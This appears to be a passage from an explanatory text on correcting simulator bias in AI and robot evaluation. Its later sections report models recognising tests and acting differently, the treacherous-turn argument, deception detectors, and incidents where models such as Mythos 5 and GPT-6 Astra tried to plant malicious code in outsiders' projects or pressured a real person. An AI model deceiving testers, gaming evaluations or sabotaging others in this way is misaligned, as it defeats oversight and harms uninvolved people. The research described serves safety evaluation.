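With participants in the United States, the overall success rate was 45.2%, less than 5 points from the simulated rate. But the gap averaged 15.1 points across levels of difficulty. People succeeded 31% of the time on tasks where the simulated customer never had, and 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three runs out of five. They did better than the simulated customer on the first group and worse on the second, so the gaps partly cancel in the overall rate.

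Some of the gap on the hardest tasks comes from how the researchers chose them. A task with a true simulated success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row. If the researchers had run the hardest tasks again with simulated customers, some would probably have succeeded.

The selection cannot explain the differences between groups, because everyone did tasks from the same set. The success rate was 50.6% for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated rate of 50% is almost exact for the first group and more than 10 points too high for the second. In a shop whose customers mostly speak African American Vernacular English, a simulation that looks accurate for the whole country will understate the error.

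Results also depend on which language model plays the customer. Across all 115 shop tasks, the same agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% among the four models tried. A tester who reports a result from one model should at least try another.

### Ranking chatbots with simulated people

Simulated users have done better at ranking. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four chatbots, without knowing which was which, and rank them. GPT-4o then played each person, using a profile based on what the person had written about themselves two years earlier. The simulated people held their own conversations and ranked the chatbots in the same overall order as the real people. The correlation between the chatbots' estimated popularity in the two experiments was 0.98, although four chatbots are a small sample.

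The individual rankings were much less accurate. For any two chatbots, a simulated person preferred the same one as the real person only about 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When GPT-4o instead ranked the chatbots from the real person's conversations, agreement rose to about 61%. People's own scores and rankings agreed about 79% of the time, so their inconsistency explains only some of the disagreement.

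The overall ranking held up partly because the researchers had shuffled the order of the chatbots. In its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the chatbot listed first as the best in 45% of trials and the one listed last in 7%. People showed little such bias. Shuffling spread GPT-4o's bias evenly over the four chatbots, so it cancelled out in the total, but shuffling can't make a single simulated judgement reliable. Simulated people are therefore a reasonable way to find the most popular chatbot, but they are poor at identifying the best one for a particular person.

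Models newer than GPT-4o may imitate people better. But in the τ-bench study of 31 language models, those with greater general ability were not reliably better simulated customers.

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of simulating users on 351 real sessions in which people had worked with AI agents on websites, games and other projects. One simulator ranked the agents most like real users did, but a different one best reproduced real users' behaviour, goals and requirements. A tester who wants only a ranking might reasonably prefer the first, but its success at ranking is little evidence that its simulated users would notice the same faults as real ones.

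The researchers also deliberately damaged a simulator in ten ways, such as changing the simulated user's goal or telling the user to approve broken work. Three existing sets of quality measures detected only five or six of the ten, and their combined scores were higher for simulated users who approved broken work than for unaltered ones. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, but they had designed both the measures and the damage.

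Making simulated users stop early improved some of their realism scores. The unaltered simulated users wrote more messages than real people, so cutting their sessions short brought the average number of messages closer to the real one. A developer who adjusted the simulator to match the length of real conversations could end up with simulated users who leave before checking the work.

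## How can a few real trials correct a simulator's bias?

A simulator can run thousands of trials of a system, but the error rate it gives may be several points too high or too low. A few real trials can provide a rough estimate of this bias. The tester repeats each real trial in simulation, subtracts the simulated result from the real one, and adds the average difference to the error rate from the large simulation. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the general method, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023.

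### The estimate and its precision

Let Y be 1 if the system fails a real trial and 0 if it succeeds, and let f be the result of the same trial in simulation. (Y is the result of a trial here, not a label.) With n paired trials and N further trials in simulation only, the estimate is

estimate = (1/N)·Σ fⱼ + (1/n)·Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ).

The second average is the rectifier. If all the situations are drawn at random from the context, then in expectation the first average equals the simulator's failure rate, and the rectifier equals the real failure rate minus the simulator's. The simulator's rate cancels when the two are added, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the simulator is. If a broken simulator reported a failure every time, the first average would be 1 and the rectifier would be the failure rate in the real trials minus 1, so the estimate would equal the failure rate in the real trials.

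A bad simulator does make the estimate less precise. The two averages come from separate trials, so their variances add up, as *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows:

Var(estimate) = Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N.

Running more simulations shrinks only the second term. Real trials alone would give a variance of Var(Y)/n, so simulation helps only if Y − f varies less than Y does. When the real and simulated failure rates are similar, this requires the correlation between Y and f to be above about one half.

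Suppose a tester runs 100 paired trials of a delivery robot, with these results:

| | Fails in simulation | Succeeds in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in reality | 10 | 10 |
| Succeeds in reality | 2 | 78 |

The robot fails 20% of the real trials and 12% of the simulated ones, so the rectifier is 8 percentage points. In another 10,000 simulated trials it fails 14% of the time, which makes the corrected estimate 22%. The standard error is 3.4 points, compared with 4.0 for the real trials alone. The uncorrected 14% has a standard error of only 0.35 points, but it is probably about 8 points too low.

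How much a simulator helps here depends on the correlation between real and simulated results across single trials of one system. High correlations between the average scores of several robot policies, such as the 0.98 for one world model, don't guarantee a high correlation between single trials. In the small-car experiments of Lambertenghi and colleagues, the real and simulated failures occurred in different tests. Pairing those runs gives a correlation of about −0.26, so the simulation would have barely helped correct the real estimate.

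### Tuning the weight on the simulator

A tester can guard against a poor simulator by giving it less weight:

estimate = Ȳ + λ·(F − f̄).

Here Ȳ and f̄ are the real and simulated failure rates in the paired trials, and F is the simulated failure rate in the other N trials. Setting λ to 1 gives the earlier formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulator. Any λ fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, because F and f̄ are equal on average.

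Statisticians call f a control variate, a quantity that correlates with the one of interest and whose average is easier to learn. In the example, f̄ is 12% and F is 14%, so the 100 paired situations were slightly easier than usual for the simulated robot. They were probably easier for the real robot too, so the tester should raise the estimate of the real failure rate a little.

The best weight is

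λ = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N)·Var(f)],

and it gives a variance of

[Var(Y)/n]·[1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)],

where ρ is the correlation between Y and f. Even unlimited simulation therefore cuts the variance by no more than ρ². A correlation of 0.5 saves at most 25% of the real trials, 0.7 saves 49%, and 0.9 saves 81%. For the delivery robot, ρ is 0.58 and the best λ is 0.71. The tuned estimate is 21.4% with a standard error of 3.3 points, about what 151 real trials would give.

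Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when every result is either a success or a failure, no unbiased method that uses only these results can do better.

The tester has to estimate λ from the few paired trials, and a bad estimate can add more error than the simulator removes. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed that for results that follow a bell curve, tuning λ beats using real trials alone only if the correlation is at least 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of paired trials. The threshold is 0.24 for n = 20 and 0.10 for n = 100.

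Even a perfect simulator's results may correlate weakly with real ones, because chance affects each trial. Suppose a robot fails 30% of the time with half the objects and 70% of the time with the other half, and the simulator reproduces these rates exactly. One real run and one simulated run with the same object then have a correlation of only 0.16. Averaging many simulated runs per object raises the correlation to 0.4, but that cuts the variance by only 16%. The remaining variance comes from chance within each real run, which no simulator can predict.

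### SureSim: a robot arm and 120 toys

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested their version of the method, SureSim, on a real robot arm. The first policy they tested had learned from 200 demonstrations to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate. To measure how well it would handle other objects, they collected about 120, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph.

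They scored each real attempt from 0 (no grasp) to 1 (complete success) and averaged five attempts per object, from different starting positions. In simulation they ran 20 slightly shifted versions of each starting position and averaged the scores. They also used the same random seeds in both settings, since this policy's movements are partly random.

Each analysis used 60 of the objects as paired trials (300 physical attempts) and up to 700 other objects in simulation only. The researchers repeated the analysis with 100 random selections of 60 objects. The correlation between real and simulated scores averaged 0.72. The 90% confidence interval for the average score was 0.187 wide with real trials alone and 0.16 wide with SureSim. To get an interval that narrow without simulation, the researchers would have needed about 80 objects, so SureSim saved about 25% of the hardware trials.

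The other policy was π0, a general-purpose robot model fine-tuned on seven objects. With four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%. The fourth position was harder than the others in both reality and simulation. Without it, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and SureSim saved nothing. The remaining real scores averaged 0.98 with a variance of only 0.014, while the differences between real and simulated scores had a variance of 0.029.

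A simulator may be useful across a broad range of situations because it distinguishes easy ones from hard ones. If a restricted context includes only easy situations, the same simulator may have no predictive value there.

### Why SureSim saved 25% and not 48%

For the tomato policy, the variance was 0.104 for the real scores and 0.054 for the rectifier's differences. In a large sample, simulation would therefore save about 48% of the real trials, nearly twice the saving SureSim achieved.

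Much of the shortfall probably comes from the type of confidence interval. Badithela and colleagues wanted an interval guaranteed to hold for any number of trials and any distribution of scores between 0 and 1. Such an interval has to allow for extreme results that the sample missed. SureSim makes the possible extremes larger because it multiplies each real-minus-simulated difference by (n + N)/n before combining it with the simulated scores. With 60 paired trials (n) and 700 others (N), this factor is 12.7, so the method has to allow for combined values from about −13 to 14.

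They also computed separate intervals for the rectifier and the simulated average and added them. The rectifier's differences range only from −1 to 1, but the two intervals have to share the 10% risk of error. This version needed far more simulated trials to become competitive. In both versions, more simulation could not reduce the total uncertainty below that of the rectifier.

A tester could get closer to 48% with ordinary large-sample intervals, but these can be too narrow when n is small. In a separate experiment, Badithela and colleagues treated one simulator setting as reality to check the intervals against a nearly known answer. Intervals from an existing control-variate method, which estimates its variance from the paired trials, appeared to miss the answer more often as the researchers added simulated trials.

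### Extra objects from another collection

SureSim's guarantee assumes that the paired trials and the extra simulated trials are random draws from the same context. The experiment did not quite meet this condition. The extra objects came from RoboCASA, a library of 3D models, because no large collection of real objects with matching models exists. The researchers removed models, such as plates, that had no counterpart among the real objects, but this does not make the two collections equivalent.

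In the summary figures, π0's average score in simulation was 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the extra ones (with all four starting positions). The rectifier cannot correct this difference, because it compares reality and simulation only on the paired objects. π0's average real score was 0.825, but combining the averages as SureSim does gives about 0.78. If the 120 toys are the context, the estimate is almost 5 points too low, and extra simulation would make it more precise without correcting the error. The same calculation for the tomato policy gives a shift of just over 1 point.

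Even if the library represents the world's kitchen objects better than the 120 toys do, the real trials used the toys, so the rectifier may not apply to the library's objects.

### X4Val: learning from unpaired trials

Pairing requires the tester to recreate each real situation in the simulator, which can be impossible without exact measurements of where everything was. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) replaces the paired simulation with a neural network that predicts a trial's result from a description of the situation. The network can learn from simulations, older versions of the system or tests in other countries. Its prediction takes the place of f.

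Correcting the network's bias still requires real trials that the network did not train on. Luo and colleagues therefore rotate the real trials as in cross-validation, always computing the correction on those left out of training.

One trial of X4Val estimated how accurate a driving policy trained on American recordings was in Germany, measured by how far its planned position was from the actual one after three seconds. The available data were German test results, nearly 87,000 German scenes without results, and earlier American results for training the network. X4Val cut the variance of the estimate by 15% to 20% compared with using the German results alone, equivalent to having 18% to 25% more German tests.

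In another experiment, with a driving simulator standing in for reality, they estimated the performance of a new version of a driving policy from 200 test results, 257 scenes without results, and 1,000 results for each of five older versions. The variance of the estimate fell by 38.4%. Signals available for each scene had a correlation of about 0.83 with the test results, which would allow a 69% reduction with unlimited untested scenes. With only 257, the formula for the tuned estimate allows about 39%. Collecting more scenes, which needs no testing, might therefore have helped more than improving the network.

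X4Val also reduced the variance in a test with a real robot arm stacking blocks. The researchers trained the network on 5,000 simulated attempts by a different policy, then on 100 real attempts. They also photographed 200 more block arrangements without running the robot. Photographing a table takes much less effort than running and resetting a robot.

### MetaFine: twenty real trials

*Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar procedure in MetaFine, a framework for testing robots on delicate tasks. A laboratory scans its workspace with a phone, MetaFine turns the scan into a simulated copy, and the robot attempts its task in the same randomly chosen situations in both.

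They tested π0 and its successor π0.5 on grasping a block shaped like the letter E. Each policy had 1,000 simulated trials and three separate sets of 20 paired trials. Another 300 real trials supplied a reference value. The table gives the estimated success rates.

| Policy and method | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, real trials only | 75% | 55% | 75% | 65.0% |
| π0.5, corrected simulation | 70% | 66% | 71% | 65.0% |
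| π0, real trials only | 65% | 65% | 55% | 60.3% |
| π0, corrected simulation | 57% | 57% | 62% | 60.3% |

The standard deviation across the three sets fell from 11.5 points to 2.6 for π0.5 and from 5.8 to 2.9 for π0. This looks far better than SureSim's result, but three sets are too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably.

The individual pairs suggest a much smaller benefit, if any. For π0.5, the simulation gave the wrong result in 19 of the 60 paired trials, and its correlation with the real results was only 0.32. By the variance formula, corrected estimates from 20 pairs should have a standard deviation of about 12.5 points, compared with 10.4 for real trials alone. For π0, with a correlation of 0.48, the figures are 11.3 and 10.9. Chance may therefore explain much of the improvement. MetaFine uses the untuned estimate. With correlations this low, tuning would reduce the variance,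 relative to real trials alone, by at most about 10% for π0.5 and 23% for π0.

### Correcting automatic labels

The same formula works for an ordinary classifier without a simulator. The tester needs a few labelled examples, many unlabelled ones, and an automatic guess at whether the classifier is right on each example. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, used the classifier's own confidence as the guess. The labelled examples then correct the bias in the average guess.

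One test of this method used five image classifiers and ImageNet photographs, with most of the labels hidden. The method made the labelled examples about 50% more useful, so 100 labels were as useful as about 150 would have been alone. The gain fell to 29% with 10,000 labels, when the unlabelled photographs no longer greatly outnumbered the labelled ones.

For chatbots, the researchers used 16,000 comparisons in which a person had chosen the better of two answers. GPT-4o-mini judged the same pairs, and the researchers used a small number of the human choices to correct its judgements. This made the human choices 20% to 25% more informative. With other language models as judges, the gain was 20% to 35%.

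### A judge no better than the model it grades

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how much human expert grading a language model can replace when it judges a new model's answers. If the judge's verdicts are wrong at least as often as the new model's answers, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge produces.

Suppose the model answers a share e of the questions wrongly, where e is below one half, and the judge's error rate is at least e and at most one half. Then no rule for guessing from the verdict whether an answer is right beats guessing "right" every time, which is mistaken on a share e of the answers. Let r be the probability that an answer is wrong, given its verdict. The variance that remains after seeing the verdict is r(1 − r), which is at least half the smaller of r and 1 − r. That smaller number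 is the chance that the best guess is mistaken, and it averages e, so the remaining variance is on average at least e/2. The variance without the judge is e(1 − e), which is less than e, so the judge removes less than half of it.

For example, suppose the model is wrong on 10% of questions, and the judge flags all those answers plus an equal number of correct ones, so the judge is also wrong on 10% of questions. This is the best case for a judge of that accuracy, and 100 expert labels combined with it give an estimate as precise as 180 expert labels alone.

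A judge that usually agrees with experts does not necessarily reduce the number of expert labels needed. If the model is wrong on 5% of questions and the judge flags a random 5% of answers as wrong, the judge agrees with the experts 90.5% of the time, and the share of answers it flags matches the model's error rate. But its verdicts are uncorrelated with the model's mistakes, so they save no labels.

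Without correction, a judge that is less accurate than the classifiers it scores can reverse their ranking. Suppose several binary classifiers are right wherever the judge is right, and each is also right on some of the cases the judge gets wrong. The best classifier is right on the most of those cases, so it disagrees with the judge most often and gets the lowest score.

In experiments with multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, the possible gain from a judge's yes-or-no verdicts stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities helped somewhat. The limit is higher when judging is easier than answering, for example when a program can check a solution that is hard to find. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from a factor of two to four.

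Dorner and colleagues' result applies to any yes-or-no substitute for the true outcome, including a simulator's prediction of whether a trial will fail. Suppose a vehicle fails 1% of its real trials. A simulator that wrongly predicts 1% or more of individual trials can at most halve the number of real trials needed. Safer systems fail less often, so a simulator must be more accurate to exceed this limit.

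Rare failures also make the usual confidence intervals unreliable. If a system passes 60 real trials and their 60 simulated copies, the rectifier and its estimated variance are both zero. The interval will be extremely narrow, even though, by the zero-failure rule, the failure rate could be nearly 5%.

### Where the real trials must come from

A rectifier is valid only for the context where the real trials took place. Suppose a simulator understates a detector's error by 2 percentage points in daylight and 15 points at night. If 90% of the paired trials take place in daylight, the rectifier averages 3.3 points. Adding it to the simulated error for night driving would still leave the estimate 11.7 points too low.

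Boyeau and colleagues tested such a mismatch by drawing the labelled photographs mainly from those that resembled one ImageNet category, while the unlabelled ones represented the whole collection. With 50 labels, the 90% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy only 50% of the time. With 500 labels, they contained it 16% of the time, because the intervals had narrowed around the wrong value. Weighting the labelled examples to match the whole collection raised the coverage to between 91% and 94%. Such weighting works only under covariate shift, which means that the two sets contain different mixes of photographs but the relation between photographs and labels is the same in both.

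Luo and colleagues make the same distinction in X4Val. Data from other places may train the network, but the scenes and real trials in the final estimate must come from the place where the system will operate. The system under test must also be the current version, because a new version may fail in situations where the old one and the simulator agreed.

The tester should choose the paired situations at random from within the context. Badithela and colleagues suggest concentrating real trials where the simulator is least reliable. Doing so would require the same kind of weights as active testing.

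Without real trials, there is no rectifier. For the unbuilt New Orleans light-rail line, a tester could compare virtual and real passengers in Norfolk and apply the difference to the New Orleans simulation. That would correct the New Orleans estimate only if the simulator's bias were the same in both cities, which no data from Norfolk could confirm.

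## What if the system being tested reacts to the simulation itself?

The corrections so far assume that a system behaves the same way in the same situation, whether or not it is being tested. But if a task shows signs of being artificial, a language model may behave better because someone is checking, or worse because nothing real is at stake.

Suppose a simulation is perfect except that the model can sometimes tell it from real use. Let a be the share of simulated trials that the model takes for tests, and b the share of real ones. The model fails at rate m₁ when it takes the situation for a test and at rate m₀ when it does not. Then

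simulated rate = a·m₁ + (1 − a)·m₀,

real rate = b·m₁ + (1 − b)·m₀,

and subtracting one from the other gives

real rate − simulated rate = (a − b)·(m₀ − m₁).

If a model classifies 80% of simulated trials and 5% of real cases as tests, and fails in 1% of the cases it classifies as tests and 10% of the others, its failure rate is 2.8% in simulation and 9.55% in real use. Running a million more simulated trials would only make the 2.8% estimate more precise. The two rates are equal if the model cannot tell tests from real use, or if it behaves the same in both.

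A reaction to the simulation itself still comes from a difference between simulated and real inputs, so the total variation bound covers it. In practice, it is harder to deal with than ordinary simulation error. Unrealistic camera grain doesn't affect a pedestrian detector that ignores it, but any sign of artificiality may affect a model that can treat it as evidence of a test. A newer model may also detect signs that its predecessor missed, so a simulator that worked for the older model may fail for the newer one. Paired trials help only if the model treats the real trials as real.

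### The safety test objection

This problem first came up in arguments about hypothetical AI systems far more capable than people. The philosopher John Danaher described a "safety test objection" to predictions of AI catastrophe. The objection is that developers could test an AI in a constrained environment before releasing it, and rigorous testing should ensure that it doesn't threaten humanity's existence.

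*Context disaster*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, argues that random samples from one distribution give statistical guarantees only about further samples from the same distribution. A weak AI under supervision and a powerful AI without it are different distributions. The weak AI's good behaviour may still be evidence about how the powerful one will behave, but that depends on how the two cases are related.

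The article describes three ways the relation could break down. First, the AI may gain new options. An AI that aims to make people smile may at first be able to do so only by being useful, but later by giving them drugs. Second, more computation may cause part of the system to behave in ways nobody has seen before. Third, the AI may take a "treacherous turn", behaving as its programmers want only until they can no longer stop it. Only the treacherous turn involves a reaction to being tested. The article's formulas distinguish it from the problem of new options by what the AI expects during testing. The programmers expect a good outcome at that stage in both cases. The AI expects one too when the problem is new options, but in a treacherous turn it expects an outcome the programmers would consider bad.

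In his answer to Danaher, Eliezer Yudkowsky compares such an AI to a con man. Before a deal worth billions, a con man would hand over five dollars on request just as an honest partner would, so handing it over is no evidence of honesty. Similarly, if there is a 10% chance that a system is deceptive, and it would pass every test whether it was deceptive or honest, the chance is still 10% after a thousand passes.

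The argument is weaker if the deception is imperfect. If a deceptive system has an independent 1% chance of giving itself away in each test, 300 passes in a row would lower the 10% to about 0.5%. How much evidence a passed test provides therefore depends on how reliably the system recognises tests and how much its behaviour changes when it does.

### How well models recognise tests

Researchers usually measure recognition by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it comes from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues did this with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). Guessing would give an AUROC, the ranking measure used earlier for hospital records, of 0.5. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents using tools.

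In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 of them from tests. They asked each model up to five questions, chosen using a separate part of the data to bring out that model's ability. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 across 12 models, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

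The results depend heavily on the method, including the wording of the questions. Needham and colleagues chose their questions for one model, and with those questions some other models scored up to 0.08 lower than they could have. On two sets of work-like test tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motive behind the task, but usually did when asked where the task came from. The model that wrote the replies in the real transcripts accounted for 11% of the variation in scores, because every model rated replies by Claude models as more like real use. A tester who collects real transcripts from one company's model and test transcripts from another's may be measuring differences in style.

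The choice of tests matters at least as much. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts. The model labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each type of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. In its written reasoning, it mostly cited obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

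The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, got much lower figures by basing its simulations on real work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) summarised coding tasks the institute's staff had given an AI assistant, then had another model simulate the user and the computer for the same tasks. When three Claude models were shown a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the simulated one, the best was right 62% of the time and most did worse than guessing.

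The same simulator was far less convincing when the task was an opportunity to sabotage safety research, and the models often flagged the situation as unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment, which better simulation can reduce, from suspicion caused by the task itself, which it can't. Suspicion caused by the task does not necessarily bias the result, since the same task might look equally suspicious in real use. But nobody can check whether it does if the task almost never occurs in real use.

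A model that can identify a test when asked may not raise the possibility unprompted. In the sabotage study, a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases when it could reason in writing first, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. The simulating model could rewind a conversation after the tested model mentioned this, so testers who count only the final version of each conversation get a lower figure than those who count every version.

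### Recognising a test and acting on it

Recognition biases a test only if it changes the model's behaviour. The second factor in the formula, m₀ − m₁, is that change, and it is much harder to measure because the tester cannot directly see how a model interprets a situation. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the internal activity associated with recognising tests changed safety-related behaviour, so the effect is not always zero. It can go in either direction.

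OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) followed the model o3 through a stage of training meant to improve its abilities. This stage included no alignment tests, yet the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also tracked the model's broader reasoning about how someone outside the scenario might grade or monitor it. Between the end of that stage and o3's release, such reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs in a test about falsifying records, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Over the same period, in a test of deliberate underperformance, the reasoning rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%.

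The results are mixed partly because a model can correctly identify a test and still be wrong about which answer the testers want. In the first test, the fall may have occurred because the model improved, or because it stopped writing down reasoning that still affected what it did. Training meant to make models behave better can also make the results harder to interpret. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, some of this training at least doubled how often o3 showed awareness of being tested.

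In July 2026, during a UK AI Security Institute hacking exercise, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real person's unrelated software project while stating that the person was simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, then tested eight models in 100 simulated exercises with similar opportunities. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and three newer Anthropic models in 1% or fewer.

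These rates are hard to interpret because models may react to the test itself. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may attack more readily than it would in reality, so the test overstates the danger. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. The test can also understate the danger, because a model may hold back if it concludes that someone is testing its alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say whether the fall from 60% reflects better behaviour or better recognition of tests. Comparing runs with and without stated suspicion would not settle this, because the scenarios that arouse suspicion may also differ in how tempting the attack is.

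Changing the evidence while keeping the task the same is more informative. The researchers replayed the July incident in simulation and added up to 16 statements to the model's notes indicating that the target was a real, uninvolved person. As they added more statements, Mythos 5 increasingly answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack in all 25 runs with all 16 statements. A model's answers about its situation can therefore be a poor guide to its actions, although the model might have recognised that this experiment was also a simulation.

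The incident also shows the importance of b, the rate at which a model mistakes real use for a test. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found statements about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic. A model that behaves worse in what it takes to be a simulation will sometimes behave worse in real use. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model wrote that nothing was real.

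### Testing a deception detector without confirmed deception

Even if a model does not recognise a test, the test is of little use unless someone can tell whether the model behaved honestly. Several research groups are building deception detectors, classifiers that examine a model's output or internal activity and flag attempts to mislead. The most concerning context is strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve a goal. Calculating a detector's miss rate in that context requires confirmed cases of strategic deception.

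Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack such cases and use doubtful substitutes. Some of these substitutes may be reflexes. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without any idea of what its owner believes. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may not be trying to make Alice believe anything.

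Other examples may be role-play. In one item from MASK, a set of honesty tests, the model acts as a secret service agent who guards classified documents and has to tell the president whether they are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false answer, but it also described the agent's posture and expression, as if writing fiction. Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they were likely to see such instructions in real use, and most rated them much less plausible than instructions written by real customers. When asked to guess the job of the person who wrote the test instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered "AI safety researcher".

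A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. After Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Its claim to be Qwen may be closer to an honest mistake than a lie, though a researcher might label it a lie.

Wrong labels can make a detector look far better than it is. Suppose a detector is built to catch strategic lies, but 90% of the test examples labeled "deceptive" are role-play. If it flags 95% of the role-played lies and 20% of the strategic ones, its measured detection rate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5%, even though it misses 80% of strategic lies.

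Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the problem and find none sufficient. Detecting any statement that the model treats as false is a broader target, but it still requires knowing what the model believes. A model's written reasoning sometimes includes an intention to deceive, which makes labelling easy, but a detector tested only on those cases may fail when the intention is unwritten. Researchers can train a false belief or a habit of lying into a model, but then have to check whether the model holds the belief or whether the habit is just a reflex. Behaviour in ordinary use is more realistic but has more possible explanations. Smith and colleagues do not rule out that detectors developed on simple lies also work on strategic ones, but they argue that nobody can currently test this.

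The July incident happened outside the laboratory, and it is hard to label for the reasons they give. Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a real person, which looks like strategic deception. But it also stated that the person was simulated, so a sceptic could call it role-play. Whether the case counts as deception depends on how seriously to take that statement, and Järviniemi and colleagues found frequent invalid justifications for it.

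### Tests built from real conversations

If models recognise artificial tests, a tester can start from real situations instead. Researchers at OpenAI proposed this in December 2025 under the name "production evaluations", and Williams and colleagues developed it into a forecasting method. They take a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply, and a grading model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader checks the new model's real replies, so the researchers can compare the forecast with the outcome.

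This greatly reduced how often the model recognized that it was being tested. On three measures, the rates for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real ones. The gap was much larger for conventional alignment tests, where GPT-5.2 wrote that it was in an alignment test 1.2% to 26.8% of the time, compared with 0.018% in real conversations.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. Williams and colleagues finalized these forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at the real outcomes.

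| Misbehaviour | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Passing off a calculation as a web search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

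The method was best at predicting the direction of large changes. It was right for 12 of the 13 kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. OpenAI's usual test, which consists of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right for 7 of the 13. The correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but it was high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every release. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor was about as accurate overall as using the method, since many rates barely changed.

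The largest error, in the last row, was 21-fold. To find the cause, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from its own release. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulated and real set-ups, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

Tools are particularly hard to simulate because a model may need to read files or websites that have since changed. In a separate experiment on internal coding work, another model simulated the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to pick out the real continuation chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model could consult the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

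Outsiders rarely have access to private conversations. When Williams and colleagues instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The forecasts also depend on the grader. If the grader misses some form of deception both before and after release, the forecast and the outcome will agree, but both will be too low.

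OpenAI now publishes such forecasts, and its system card for GPT-5.6 includes them for both ChatGPT and internal use. But a forecast for ordinary use may not tell us much about behaviour in a rare context. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Astra's system card. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested both models on difficult hacking exercises with OpenAI's safeguards switched off. Astra tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 29% of runs, against 6% for Sol. These results can both be right because the contexts are so different. But the researchers think some of Astra's behaviour may have occurred because it recognised that the hacking exercises were artificial.

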